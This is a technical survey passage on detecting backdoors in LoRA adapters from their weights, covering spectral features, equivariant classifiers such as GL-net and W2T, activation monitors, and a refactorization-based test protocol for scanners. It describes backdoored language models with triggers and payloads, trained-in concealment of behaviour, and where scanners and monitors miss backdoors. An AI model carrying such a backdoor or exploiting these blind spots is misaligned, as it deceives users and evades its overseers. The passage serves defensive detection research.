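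*Learning on LoRAs* describes an experiment that shows what can and can't be learned about an adapter's training set from its spectrum. The researchers trained two adapters for each of the 1,023 non-empty selections from ten image classes, such as churches and golf balls. Each training set had one image per selected class. They then trained classifiers on the 2,046 adapters to predict either the number of images or which classes were present. One classifier was GL-net, a network that shrinks both factors before multiplying them.

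| Classifier input | Correct number of images | Correct presence of each class |
|---|---|---|
| Raw factors | 20.9% | 49.6% |
| Factors aligned to a template | 35.2% | 87.8% |
| Singular values | 73.1% | 65.6% |
| Whole update | 31.6% | 88.9% |
| GL-net | 46.8% | 90.4% |

Singular values were by far the best input for counting images, but they were much worse than the whole update for identifying classes. For comparison, always answering "five images" would be right about 25% of the time, and guessing whether a class is present would be right half the time.

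GL-net seems to have counted images by identifying the classes and adding them up. If each class prediction is right 90.4% of the time, the total should be exactly right 46.1% of the time, which is almost GL-net's actual accuracy. The same strategy would have given the singular-value classifier an accuracy of only 21%, so it must have used something else, presumably the effect of training-set size on the strengths.

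Adapters for a small language model showed a similar contrast. Singular values predicted an adapter's validation loss almost perfectly (R² = 0.999), but identified its data sources with only 55.1% accuracy, compared with 62.5% for the whole update. A scanner that uses only singular values may therefore catch backdoors whose training leaves an unusual pattern in those values. It is unlikely to distinguish a harmful response to a trigger from a harmless one that took similar training.

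### Spectra of separate attention heads

For query, key and value projections, a scanner can compute a separate spectrum for each head from that head's rows of B, as Pitzalis and colleagues do. In an output projection, each head corresponds to a block of inputs, so the scanner selects that head's columns of A instead.

If each output of the running example were a separate head, the three heads would have strengths √5, √5 and 0. Swapping the first and third outputs would change these to 0, √5 and √5, so a scanner could detect this change even though it does not alter the module's overall spectrum. The scanner would still miss rotations within a head's block. With 32 heads, it would also have 32 times as many numbers, which gives a classifier more chances to fit accidental patterns in a small training set.

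The type of module may matter as well. Paul tried to distinguish adapters that favoured harmful answers from those that favoured unhelpful ones. Features of the query projections alone gave an AUROC of 0.50, those of the value projections 0.83, and both together 1.00. The test had only five adapters, so the exact figures are unreliable, but the difference between modules is some reason not to average them all together.

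### Reading a direction as words

A scanner can use the base model to interpret some singular directions. An attention layer's output projection adds to the residual stream, the vector passed from layer to layer. At the end, the model multiplies this vector by its unembedding matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. Multiplying an output direction u₁ by the same matrix gives a rough idea of which tokens that direction makes more likely.

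Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues tried this on one output projection, in layer 21 of Llama-3.2-3B. Their backdoor's payload, the text it outputs when triggered, was "HACKED". For each adapter, they listed the 20 tokens with the highest scores and recorded the position of the first one related to "HACK", or 21 if the list had none. The average position was:

| Share of poisoned training examples | Average position |
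|---|---|
| 0% (clean) | 21.0 |
| 1% | 20.35 |
| 3% | 9.59 |
| 5% | 4.75 |

Stronger poisoning made the payload easier to read, but at 1% poisoning the payload was usually absent from the list. The calculation takes about 400 million multiplications per direction and needs the unembedding matrix, but the scanner does not have to run the model.

This probe works only if the backdoor's payload consists of recognizable words and lies in the strongest channel of a module that adds to the residual stream. A backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests may have no characteristic word. The researchers also knew which word to look for, whereas a hub would need someone to read the token lists. The sign of u₁ is arbitrary, so an invariant scanner should check the lowest-scoring tokens as well as the highest-scoring ones.

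### Comparing directions with the base weights

Another approach is to look for directions that are foreign to the base model. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) compared the ten strongest singular vectors of the adapted matrix W₀ + ΔW with all the singular vectors of the base matrix W₀. They called a vector an intruder dimension if its cosine with every singular vector of W₀ was below a chosen threshold. Such vectors can exist because a direction can overlap slightly with many base vectors and strongly with none. In 4,096 dimensions, a direction can have a cosine of only 1/64 with every base singular vector.

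Ordinary LoRA adapters often have intruder dimensions, so finding them does not indicate a backdoor. Shuttleworth and colleagues found them in adapters for mathematics, code and text classification, and almost never in fully fine-tuned models. Higher learning rates produced more of them, and so did larger training sets up to a point. Intruder dimensions do cause a model to forget some of what it knew before. In one mathematics adapter, reducing the top intruder in each matrix to 30% of its strength cut forgetting by a third and lowered test accuracy by only 0.1%.

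Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, explain when intruders appear. For each module, they compute a critical strength θ̄ from the singular values of W₀. Multiplying the update by a factor s should produce an intruder once s exceeds

s* = θ̄/σ₁(ΔW)

where ΔW includes the scaling constant. If s* is below 1, the adapter should already have an intruder in that module. The predicted factor was within a factor of two of the measured one for 82% of the modules they tested.

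The formula implies that intruders mostly reflect how strong the update is relative to the base matrix. In Xie and Alanwar's rank-256 adapters, all trained on harmless data, the share of modules with intruders varied by base model, from 0% for OLMo-2 to 91% for Mistral. A raw count of intruders would therefore be a poor feature for detecting backdoors across base models. For a single base model, the count probably adds little to a classifier that already uses σ₁ for each module.

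It also takes a lot of computation. The base matrix needs only one decomposition, but a direct method must decompose the full adapted matrix for every new adapter. Xie and Alanwar use a smaller core matrix, but its sides are about as long as the shorter side of the weight matrix, so it reduces the computation for oblong modules but not for square ones.

### Using directions to monitor a model

*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) uses singular directions to monitor a model while it runs. The method subtracts the base weights from the fine-tuned weights, which for a LoRA adapter gives the update. In each layer, it takes the 20 strongest output directions of this difference for the attention output projection and another 20 for the final feed-forward matrix. As the model processes ordinary messages, the monitor records the range of cosines between the model's activations and each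 direction. It flags any message that produces a cosine outside those ranges.

Zhong and Raghunathan tested the monitor on five kinds of LoRA backdoor that made a model comply with harmful requests. It flagged every triggered response for four of them and two thirds for the fifth, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of ordinary messages. They suspect that it did worse on the fifth because that backdoor's trigger words included "2024" and "OpenAI", which also appeared in the ordinary messages.

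The monitor does not need to know the trigger, but it can detect the backdoor only when someone uses the trigger. A hub that screens an adapter before release cannot count on that. The work is still useful to a weight-only scanner as evidence about which channels contain a backdoor. In one model with a backdoor from poisoned reinforcement learning, a direction that cleanly separated triggered from untriggered prompts was only the twelfth strongest in its matrix. That model was not trained with LoRA, so the order may differ in adapters, but a scanner that keeps only the leading channel could miss a backdoor.

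An auditor could instead reduce every update to its strongest channel and ask the resulting model about unusual habits. This might expose a behaviour that further training had taught the model to hide. It can work only if the hidden behaviour is mostly in the strongest channel and the concealment is mostly in the others.

### The whole update

The whole update BA is a complete invariant. *Learning on LoRAs* proves that, on any closed and bounded set of full-rank factor pairs, a large enough network that takes BA as input can approximate every continuous invariant function to any desired accuracy. A network that takes only the singular values cannot, because it gives ΔW and −ΔW the same score. The singular values and directions used by Han and colleagues also form a complete invariant when combined, but they bring the problems with signs and tied singular values.

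Writing out whole updates takes a lot of memory. Paul did this for the query and value projections of a model with 3 billion weights, which gave about 352 million numbers per adapter. The factors hold only 2.3 million. However, a method that only compares adapters can work from the factors, because the inner product of two updates is

⟨ΔW₁, ΔW₂⟩ = tr(B₁ᵀB₂ · A₂A₁ᵀ)

with each adapter's scaling constant included in its B. Refactorizing either adapter leaves the result unchanged, and the calculation takes about 2 million operations for a 4096 × 4096 module at rank 16. Unlike the spectrum, it distinguishes the running example from its negative. The inner product of the original with itself is 10, and with its negative it is −10.

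Paul applied principal component analysis to the whole updates of the DPO adapters. This method finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The first component completely separated the adapters that favoured harmful answers from those that favoured unhelpful ones, and it was unrelated to the length of training. But all these adapters used the same random seed, so they probably started from the same A. Adapters from different people on a public hub start from different random matrices, which makes their input directions much harder to compare, so the separation might be weaker there.

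A classifier that receives the whole update may still fail to extract the relevant information. The update determines its singular values, yet in the image experiment the network given the whole update was much worse at counting images than the one given the singular values directly. The first network evidently did not learn the pattern in the singular values from about 2,000 adapters. A scanner trained on a similar number of examples may do better if it receives the singular values as separate inputs, even when it also receives the whole update.

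## Building a classifier that ignores the factorization

A scanner's designer can deal with refactorization in the training data, in the features, in the format of the input or in the layers of the network. The table compares these routes for a 4096 × 4096 module at rank 16. (The operation counts leave out constant factors.)

| Route | Guarantee | Operations per module | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
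| Train on refactorized copies | None | 2 million per copy, during training only | The classifier fails on kinds of M that the copies did not cover |
| Compute invariant features | Exact for every M | 2 million for the singular values, 268 million for the whole update | The features omit whatever distinguishes a backdoor |
| Convert to a canonical form | Exact except at ties | 2 million | The input jumps when a channel changes its sign or its place in the order |
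| Use equivariant layers | Exact for every M | 4 million at width 32 | The layers allow only a few kinds of calculation |

"Exact" here ignores rounding, which affects every route.

### Training on refactorized copies

An ordinary classifier that takes raw factors can learn to score equivalent pairs alike if its training set contains many rewritten copies of each adapter, all with the original label. This form of data augmentation appeals to people who study network weights because each of their training examples is a trained network. In *Data Augmentations in Deep Weight Spaces*, Shamsian, Zhang and colleagues (2023) stress that such examples are laborious to produce. Rewriting an adapter takes only a few matrix multiplications. In a later paper, *Improved Generalization of Weight Space Networks via Augmentations* (2024), the same group found that augmentation helped about as much as a substantially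 larger training set.

Those experiments used small networks that each store one image or shape. Neither *Learning on LoRAs* nor Han and colleagues trained a classifier on refactorized copies of adapters, so nobody seems to have measured how well this works for LoRA. Mixup, a popular augmentation, blends two training examples and their labels, so on raw factors it could cancel sign-flipped copies, as linear merging does.

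GL(r) is also awkward to sample. A rank-16 adapter with 64 modules has 64 × 256 = 16,384 degrees of freedom for refactorization, and no uniform distribution over them exists. Suppose r = 1 and M is positive. A uniform distribution would be unchanged by doubling M, so M would be as likely to fall between 1 and 2 as between 2 and 4, between 4 and 8, and so on. Infinitely many equal probabilities cannot add up to 1. The designer therefore has to favour some sizes of M over others, and a classifier trained with rescalings between 0.1 and 10 may well fail at 1,000.

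Rotations and reflections have a uniform distribution, so a designer could first balance the factors, which leaves only orthogonal M, and then train on randomly rotated copies of the balanced pair. This avoids choosing signs or an order for the channels, which could make the input change abruptly, but the classifier would still be only approximately invariant.

Lawrence and Harris (2023), in *Learning Polynomial Problems with SL(2, ℝ) Equivariance*, reached a similar conclusion for the group of 2 × 2 matrices with determinant 1, which also contains arbitrarily strong stretches. On their polynomial problems, a fully equivariant network did worse than the alternatives. They proposed instead using data augmentation or a network equivariant only to rotations. Equivariant layers are better suited to adapters than to these polynomial problems.

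### Simple classifiers on invariant inputs

If a classifier's inputs do not depend on the factorization, its output does not either, and the classifier can be very simple. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (Africa, Heine and colleagues, 2026) studies how to screen image adapters for child sexual abuse material without generating images, and uses only harmless subjects as stand-ins. Its main collection has 957 adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5, each trained on one subject from one of seven categories, including faces, birds and textures.

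For each of 16 value projections, they computed the strongest output direction u₁ with the QR method and aligned its sign. They then predicted the category with logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and turns the total into a probability. Changing only the input gave these results:

| Input | Numbers per adapter | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Three strongest output directions per module | 37,440 | 0.985 |
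| Strongest output direction per module | 12,480 | 0.979 |
| Eight largest singular values per module | 128 | 0.959 |
| Norm of each module's update | 16 | 0.850 |

The categories came from different image collections, so differences in image quality or composition may have made the task easier. But the directions also separated three age groups within a single collection of faces, with an AUROC of 0.993. For comparison, Africa and colleagues reproduced an older method that compresses the flattened raw factors. It reached 0.673 on the rank-16 adapters, although the compression may explain part of the difference.

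### How GL-net works

GL-net, the network that *Learning on LoRAs* introduces, starts from the raw factors and processes them with equivariant layers. A layer is equivariant if refactorizing its input by M refactorizes its output by the same M. GL-net's linear layer has two learned matrices, Φ and Ψ, for each module:

B̃ = ΦB
Ã = AΨᵀ

M and M⁻¹ multiply the factors on the opposite side from Φ and Ψᵀ, so they carry through the layer unchanged: Φ(BM) = (ΦB)M and (M⁻¹A)Ψᵀ = M⁻¹(AΨᵀ). The layer's width is the number of rows in Φ and Ψ. With a width of 32, the layer shrinks a 4096 × 16 factor B to 32 × 16 and a 16 × 4096 factor A to 16 × 32.

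In the running example with width 1, Φ = (1, 2, 0) and Ψ = (1, 1, 1), the original pair gives B̃ = (3, −1) and an Ã with entries 2 and 1. The sheared pair gives B̃ = (3, 8) and an Ã with entries −1 and 1. The reduced factors differ, but their product is the same: 3·2 − 1·1 = 5 and 3·(−1) + 8·1 = 5.

*Learning on LoRAs* proves that no other linear layers are equivariant. The proof uses Schur's lemma, a standard result about linear maps that commute with a group, but for GL(r) the main steps can be checked by hand. If a row b of B contributes bT to a row of B̃, for some r × r matrix T, then equivariance requires bMT = bTM for every b and every invertible M. T therefore commutes with every invertible matrix. Commuting with a diagonal matrix whose entries are all different forces T to be diagonal, and commuting with permutation matrices forces its diagonal entries to be equal. T is therefore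 a number times the identity, and the numbers for each pair of rows are the entries of Φ.

A cannot contribute to B̃. If a column a of A contributed aᵀT, choosing M = 2I would halve that contribution, but equivariance requires it to double, so T must be zero. Other modules cannot contribute either, because each module has its own M, and doubling M in one module must leave the output for another unchanged. GL-net's linear layers therefore process each module separately.

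Stacking linear layers is pointless without a nonlinear step in between, because Φ₂Φ₁ is just another matrix. The usual nonlinear step, ReLU, replaces every negative entry with zero. It is not equivariant: with M = −I, every entry changes sign, so ReLU would remove the entries it had kept and keep the ones it had removed. GL-net instead multiplies each whole row of B, and each whole column of A, by one number computed from the product:

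new row i of B = s(sum of row i of BA) × row i of B
new column j of A = s(sum of column j of BA) × column j of A

Here s is any function of one number. The sums do not depend on M, and multiplying a row by a number has the same effect before or after multiplying by M, so the step is equivariant. *Learning on LoRAs* often uses an s that is 1 for positive sums and 0 otherwise. In the running example, the row sums of BA are 3, 1 and 0, and the column sums are 4, 0 and 0. B therefore stays the same, but the second column of A becomes zero because the entries in the second column of BA, 1 and −1, sum to 0. The update becomes (2, 0, 0), (2, 0, 0), (0, 0, 0).

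At the end, GL-net multiplies the reduced factors, and M cancels. With one linear layer, the result is

B̃Ã = ΦBAΨᵀ

This is a 32 × 32 matrix, or 1,024 numbers per module. An ordinary network, called the invariant head, takes these numbers from all the modules and produces the prediction. It is the only part of GL-net that combines information from different modules.

*Learning on LoRAs* often left out the nonlinear step because one linear layer was often enough. Without that step, GL-net is equivalent to a network that takes the whole update as input and has a restricted first layer. An ordinary first layer with 32 units would need 537 million weights to process a 4096 × 4096 update. GL-net computes its 1,024 numbers with 262,144 weights, without forming the full update matrix.

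### The universality theorem

*Learning on LoRAs* proves that GL-net, despite its restricted architecture, can approximate every continuous GL-invariant function of an adapter if it can be as large as necessary, as can a network on the whole update. The result holds on any closed and bounded set of adapters in which every B and every A has full rank. For any tolerance ε > 0, some GL-net differs from the target function by less than ε everywhere on that set.

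The proof has three steps. First, full-rank pairs in different orbits have different products BA. A known theorem then implies that f is a continuous function of these products on K. Finally, a large enough ordinary network can approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded set, and GL-net contains that network as the special case where Φ and Ψ are the identity.

The first step requires full rank, because a module with B = 0 has the same product for every A. Excluding functions that depend on A in such a module does not hurt a scanner, because those functions do not describe what the adapter does.

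The theorem gives less assurance about the networks people train, because the special case in the last step does not shrink the factors. At width 32, GL-net reduces each module to 1,024 numbers, far fewer than the update's degrees of freedom, so many different updates give the same result. Training has to find a Φ and Ψ that keep the relevant differences between updates.

The theorem also shows that a large enough plain network on raw factors can approximate any invariant function, but it may not learn one from a few thousand examples. A third network in the theorem takes factors aligned to a template. The published proof for that network assumes that alignment is continuous, which is false in general by the impossibility theorem of Dym and colleagues. The conclusion still holds because alignment only rotates or reflects the factors, and the set of all rotated and reflected copies of K is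 also closed and bounded.

### How W2T works

Han and colleagues take the canonical route with W2T (weight-to-token). Their method computes the singular value decomposition of each update and turns every channel into a token, one of the vectors that a transformer processes as a sequence. Two learned projections shorten the output direction u_k and the input direction v_k, and a learned matrix combines the results into one vector z_k. The singular value then modulates this vector:

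τ_k = z_k ⊙ (1 + tanh γ_k) + β_k

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. A small network computes γ_k and β_k from log(1 + σ_k). Because tanh lies between −1 and 1, the singular value can scale each entry of z_k by anything from 0 to 2, and it can also shift the entry by β_k.

One transformer lets the r tokens within each module exchange information. W2T then averages those tokens into one vector per module, giving stronger channels more weight, and adds learned vectors that indicate the module's layer and type. A second transformer works across modules, so W2T can relate query and value projections, or early and late layers, before it makes a prediction. A final weighted average produces one vector for the whole adapter, which a classifier can use.

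W2T also has the weaknesses of singular vectors. A jump in the sign rule changes the token, and the formula may not remove the arbitrary directions of an empty channel. The weighted average ignores an empty channel's token, but the first transformer may already have passed information from that token to the module's other tokens.

### Results for GL-net

The main test in *Learning on LoRAs* uses 3,900 rank-4 adapters for the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.4, each trained on 21 pictures of one celebrity. The task is to predict an adapter's CLIP score, an automatic measure of how well generated images match their prompts. The researchers normalized the scores, so always guessing the average should give a mean squared error of about 1. They also predicted five attributes of the celebrity and, for 2,000 adapters of the small language model Qwen2, accuracy on a set of hard science questions.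 (R² is 1 for perfect predictions.)

| Network | CLIP training error | CLIP test error | Celebrity attributes correct | Science accuracy, R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, raw factors | 0.047 | 0.988 | 72.4% | 0.107 |
| Plain, aligned factors | 0.001 | 0.175 | 87.2% | 0.965 |
| Plain, singular values | 0.071 | 0.148 | 77.3% | 0.983 |
| Plain, whole update | 0.013 | 0.169 | 89.1% | 0.981 |
| GL-net | 0.009 | 0.111 | 91.3% | 0.987 |

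The network trained on raw factors had a low training error but a test error close to chance, so it mostly memorized its training adapters. This is expected given the symmetry, since each adapter started from a different random A.

The fairest way to judge the effect of symmetry is to compare the plain network on raw factors with the plain network on whole updates. Both are the same type of network, and the update contains no information that the factors lack, yet multiplying the factors cut the test error from 0.988 to 0.169. GL-net cut it further to 0.111. Symmetry therefore accounts for roughly 93% of the improvement, and GL-net's compression for the rest. The version of GL-net for this task had width 1, so it reduced each module to a single learned number.

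The network that took aligned factors as input also did well, although alignment removes only rotations and reflections. These adapters all came from one type of training, which probably kept the relative sizes of B and A fairly consistent. A collection that included merged or resized adapters would be a harder test for that network.

The plain network applied to whole updates was slightly better than GL-net at identifying which data sources a language adapter had been trained on (62.5% against 60.5%), and singular values were far better than GL-net for counting training images.

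GL-net can also process adapters of different ranks, because the size of B̃Ã does not depend on r. The researchers trained the networks to predict celebrity attributes from rank-4 adapters only, then tested them on ranks 1 to 32. GL-net and the whole-update network remained accurate at most ranks but did worse at rank 1. The singular-value network, which had to pad or truncate its inputs, did not transfer well.

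To measure running time, the researchers used adapters shaped for GPT-3 models of 125 million to 175 billion weights, with one rank-4 module per layer. GL-net needed less than a second of preprocessing per adapter at the largest size, and its prediction time barely grew with model size. The whole-update network ran out of memory. The largest GPT-3 has 96 layers of width 12,288, so the full updates take 14.5 billion numbers per adapter, compared with 9.4 million for the factors.

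*GL Equivariant Metanetworks for Learning on Low Rank Weight Spaces* (Putterman, Lim and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the work, reports that such networks estimate CLIP scores and question-answering accuracy over 50,000 times faster than standard evaluation. The networks also transfer to adapters for other base models of the same family.

### Results for W2T

Han and colleagues compared W2T with GL-net and with three common types of network applied to the raw factors. In three tasks, the networks predicted attributes of an adapter's training data. Each emotion adapter was trained on one short text, each celebrity adapter on 21 photographs of one person, and each bird adapter on one photograph. The collections had between 10,177 and 20,000 adapters. In a fourth task, the networks predicted a language adapter's accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions.

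For the fifth task, retrieval, the researchers used the networks trained on ARC-Easy, without further training, to search 1,296 adapters for ones trained on the same task as a query adapter. The metric, NDCG@10, scores the first ten results and gives more credit for relevant ones near the top. The best raw-factor method here was cosine similarity between the weights, which needs no training.

| Test | Best raw-factor method | GL-net | W2T |
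|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions, AUROC (%) | 51.8 | 47.8 | 61.3 |
| Celebrity attributes, AUROC (%) | 60.7 | 89.5 | 89.6 |
| Bird attributes, AUROC (%) | 50.4 | 69.8 | 73.7 |
| ARC-Easy, average error (percentage points) | 0.77 | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| Retrieval, average NDCG@10 (%) | 35.7 | 44.0 | 65.7 |

W2T had the best result in every row, but its retrieval average combines very different results across tasks. The search collection contained adapters for four tasks in nearly equal numbers, so a random order would score about 25%. W2T scored 99.1% for adapters trained on hard science questions and 25.0% for those trained on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems. Cosine similarity between raw weights scored 33.4% on GSM8K. GL-net scored zero on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, which means it never placed a relevant adapter in the first ten.

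### Symmetry or architecture

GL-net and W2T both handle refactorization, so any gap between them must have another cause. On the celebrity attributes, they score almost the same, and both are about 29 points above the best raw-factor network. On the bird attributes, W2T beats raw factors by 23 points and GL-net beats them by 19. Handling the symmetry probably explains most of the gain over raw factors in these two tasks.

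On the emotion task, however, GL-net did no better than guessing, even though it is also invariant to the factorization. W2T's advantage there must therefore come from its input format, its transformers or its training. Symmetry also cannot explain W2T's large advantage in retrieval. Model size is an unlikely cause, since the celebrity version of W2T had 17.8 million weights and GL-net had 23.2 million. Training might matter, because all the baselines shared one schedule while W2T had its own, with a warm-up stage.

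Han and colleagues also removed parts of W2T and tested it on the celebrity attributes. Performance fell a little without either transformer's contribution. Without the canonical form, it fell almost to the level of the raw-factor networks, so a transformer alone does not solve the problem. This supports the view that symmetry matters most on that task, but the version without the canonical form received flattened factors, so it also lost the separate channels and their singular values. A cleaner test would keep one token per channel and apply a random refactorization to each adapter before making the tokens.

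W2T may benefit more than GL-net from extra training data. When Han and colleagues increased the training set from 70% to 100% of its full size, W2T's smoothed score rose more steeply than GL-net's. They suggest that transformers can make better use of the extra examples than GL-net's linear layers. That is plausible, but the comparison covers a narrow range of training set sizes.

The two methods were nearly equal again when the base model changed. When trained on celebrity adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and tested on adapters for version 1.5, both had an AUROC of 89.2%, close to the 89.3% that W2T achieved when trained directly on version 1.5. The raw-factor networks stayed near 50%.

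### A recent model that keeps the raw factors

Some recent work on adapter weights leaves the ambiguity in place. *Adapters as Data* (Grävinghoff, Wehmeyer et al., 2026) cuts the raw A and B matrices into tokens and does not discuss refactorization. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an adapter and then tries to reconstruct it, to generate and edit adapters that each produce one synthetic face.

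Most of their adapters have rank 1, so M is a single nonzero number and two equivalent pairs can differ only in scale and sign. This difference could still affect training, because the autoencoder's error compares individual weights and would be large if the autoencoder returned the equivalent pair −B and −A.

Grävinghoff and colleagues also trained one autoencoder on both rank-1 and rank-2 adapters, padding the rank-1 adapters to fit. The perceptual distance between images from the original and reconstructed adapters, where lower is better, was 0.29 for rank 1 and 0.35 for rank 2, compared with 0.22 for an autoencoder trained only on rank 1. They attribute the higher distances to sharing one network between two ranks. The extra ambiguity at rank 2, where M has four degrees of freedom, may also contribute. Converting every adapter to balanced factors before training would be an easy test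 of this.

### Evidence from backdoored image classifiers

The benchmarks for GL-net and W2T test whether a network can recover an adapter's quality, training data or task. None of them tests backdoor detection, and a hidden trigger may affect the update much less than these properties do. The benchmarks also provide thousands of labelled adapters, far more than most backdoor collections contain.

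The closest test of equivariant networks on backdoors uses complete image classifiers instead of adapters. In *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks*, Kalogeropoulos, Bouritsas and Panagakis (2026) trained 200 backdoored ResNet-18 models for each of three attacks. The symmetry here is the reordering of neurons. One detector treats the neurons as a graph and passes information along their connections, so their order has no effect. Another uses simple statistics of each layer. The hierarchical detector also respects the symmetry, but it summarizes each layer before comparing layers with a transformer.

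| Detector | BadNets, AUROC | Blended, AUROC | WaNet, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron graph | 0.977 | 0.454 | 0.553 |
| Layer statistics | 0.986 | 0.999 | 0.997 |
| Hierarchical, with a transformer | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

The neuron-graph detector respected the right symmetry but did no better than guessing on Blended and hardly better on WaNet. More expressive layers did not help. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues suspect that the simple statistics did well because they are less prone to overfitting when training examples are scarce. A designer with only a few hundred labelled adapters should probably try a simple classifier on invariant statistics before training GL-net or W2T.

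## Testing a scanner with rewritten copies of the same adapter

A scanner's formula may be proven invariant to how an adapter is factored, but the program that computes it can still have faults. The program may leave out the scaling constant, or a rounding error may flip the sign of a singular vector. An auditor can find such faults by rewriting an adapter's factors in several ways that keep the update the same, then checking that every copy gets the same score.

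Software engineers call this approach metamorphic testing. It is useful when nobody knows the correct output. The tester transforms an existing input and checks whether the output changes as expected, as *Software Testing for Machine Learning* (2022) describes. *A Systematic Mapping Study on Testing of Machine Learning Programs* (2019) found the approach in 11 of 35 testing techniques. The main difficulty, according to *Discovering Boundary Values of Feature-based Machine Learning Classifiers through Exploratory Datamorphic Testing* (2021), is defining the relations that a program should satisfy. For adapters, the algebra of refactorization provides these relations.

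A search of the preprint literature found no published test of a backdoor scanner on refactorized adapters. The closest is Han and colleagues' test of W2T, which predicts other properties of adapters. They refactorized each adapter with 30 random matrices at each of several strengths. Even at the greatest strength, W2T's internal summary of an adapter hardly changed, and its predictions mostly stayed the same. A version that read the raw factors did much worse on both measures. However, these results are averages, and a hub also needs worst-case results because a single changed verdict can let a backdoored adapter through.

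### The protocol

1. Choose clean and backdoored adapters that played no part in training the scanner, including some that score close to its threshold.
2. Convert their factors to 64-bit numbers and make the copies listed in the next table, with a different M for each module. Round each copy once, to the format in which it will be stored.
3. Compute the updates of the original and the copy in 64-bit arithmetic, using the scaling constant from each configuration file. Confirm that they agree within tolerance.
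4. Score the original and all its copies.
5. For each kind of copy, report the largest change in score and the share of verdicts that flip, separately for clean and backdoored adapters.

The auditor can do step 3 without forming the full matrices, because the difference between two updates is itself a product of thin factors, [B₁ −B₂] · [A₁ ; A₂], and the QR method gives its norm. The auditor should also run the known triggers on a few copies of the backdoored adapters to check that the files load correctly and the backdoors still work.

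*Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) follows the same order when auditing gradient-based measurements. If rewriting a model changes its outputs, the audit is invalid, because the measurements may have changed for that reason. One of Kim's results shows why an audit should cover decisions as well as scores. Two equivalent versions of a text classifier made identical predictions, but a gradient-based pruning method removed different attention heads from each. The choices differed in only 4 of 22 heads, yet one pruned model had an accuracy of 50.9% and the other 94.8%.

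If no verdict flips in a random sample of 100 adapters, the true share of adapters with a flip could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. Testing more copies of the same 100 adapters does little to lower that limit.

### The copies and what they expose

| Copy | How to make it | Fault it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering and signs | Shuffle the columns of B and the rows of A together, and negate some matching pairs | Reading factor entries by position |
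| Rotation | Use a random orthogonal M | Treating single columns of B as meaningful, or a sign rule that jumps |
| Uniform rescaling | Use M = 1024·I | Measuring ‖B‖, ‖A‖ or their ratio |
| Uneven rescaling | Use a diagonal M with different powers of two | Measuring ‖B‖·‖A‖, or correcting only the overall balance of the factors |
| General M | Use condition numbers of 10, 1,000 and 1,000,000 | Any remaining dependence, or unstable arithmetic |
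| Padded rank | Add empty components, raise α to match, and mix the components with a general M | Dividing by the stored rank, or counting empty components |
| α traded against size | Double α and halve B | Leaving out the scaling constant |

The order of the tests helps with diagnosis. For example, a scanner that passes the rotation test but fails uniform rescaling probably measures the size of a factor. The condition number of M is its largest singular value divided by its smallest. To build an M with condition number κ, the auditor can multiply a random orthogonal matrix, a diagonal matrix with entries from √κ down to 1/√κ, and another random orthogonal matrix.

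Rotation can expose a bad sign rule because it changes the solver's rounding errors. If a rule makes the largest entry positive, these errors can flip the sign when two entries tie for largest, as in the running example. In a large test, this fault would appear as a few large score changes among many negligible ones.

Padding can change a scanner's features even when they are computed from singular values. Pitzalis and colleagues include the excess kurtosis of the singular values (their kurtosis minus 3) among their features. In the running example, the singular values are 2√2 and √2, and their excess kurtosis is −2. Padding the adapter to rank 3 adds a zero to the list and raises the excess kurtosis to −1.5. The result can also depend on the algorithm used to compute the singular values. For one attention head of Llama-2-7B at rank 16, the QR method returns 16 singular values, while decomposing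 the full 128 × 4096 block returns 128, nearly all of them zero. Removing the zeros before computing the kurtosis would solve both problems. Pitzalis and colleagues tested their scanner on ranks missing from its training set, but they used newly trained adapters, so the results do not show the effect of padding alone.

Several published formulas would fail the last test because Lelle, Pitzalis and colleagues, and Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues all define the update as BA, without α/r. Changing α and rescaling the matrices to compensate would change 11 of Pitzalis and colleagues' 16 numbers per attention head and 8 of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues' 20 numbers per adapter. Omitting α/r is harmless if it is the same for every adapter in a collection, but it varies among adapters uploaded to a public hub. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) avoids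 the problem by including α/r in the update before comparing models.

### Controls that should fail

The auditor should also test a classifier trained on flattened raw factors. If its scores do not change, the copies may be too similar to the originals, or the software may have loaded the same file every time. *Learning on LoRAs* gives a simple example of how such a classifier can fail. A network that outputs the top-left entry of B might return 1 for the original and 0 after two columns are swapped.

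A classifier that reads factors aligned to a template is a useful second control. It should pass the tests for reordering, signs and rotation but fail the one for uniform rescaling. This pattern would confirm that the copies test different properties.

Each control must first separate the clean original adapters from the backdoored ones reasonably well, because a classifier that gives every adapter the same score passes every invariance test. For the same reason, a scanner's results on these tests mean little without its detection accuracy.

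### Setting the tolerance

Rounding a number changes it by at most a fraction u of its size. This fraction is 2⁻⁸, or about 0.4%, in bfloat16, and 2⁻²⁴, or about 6 in 100 million, in 32-bit storage. Let B′ and A′ be a copy's factors, and let |B′| be B′ with every entry replaced by its absolute value. Each entry of the update is a sum of r products. Rounding both factors changes each product by at most about 2u of its size, so

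‖error‖ ≤ 2u · ‖ |B′| |A′| ‖

Dividing the right-hand side by ‖BA‖ gives the tolerance as a share of the update. It stays close to 2u unless large terms cancel.

The shear in the running example shows this cancellation. If M has rows (1, s) and (0, 1), the second entry in the top row of the update is (s + 1) − s = 1. For s = 1000, two numbers of about 1,000 have to cancel to leave 1. For s of 1 or more, the tolerance is 2u√(1 + 0.8s²):

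| s | Condition number of M | Tolerance in 32-bit | Tolerance in bfloat16 | Actual error in bfloat16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11 | 0.00003% | 2.2% | 0 |
| 30 | 902 | 0.0003% | 21% | 0 |
| 1000 | 1 million | 0.01% | 700% | 45% |

The first two errors are zero only because bfloat16 can store whole numbers up to 256 exactly, and real weights are rarely whole numbers. At s = 1000, rounding removes the second channel, and a tolerance of 700% would let almost anything pass.

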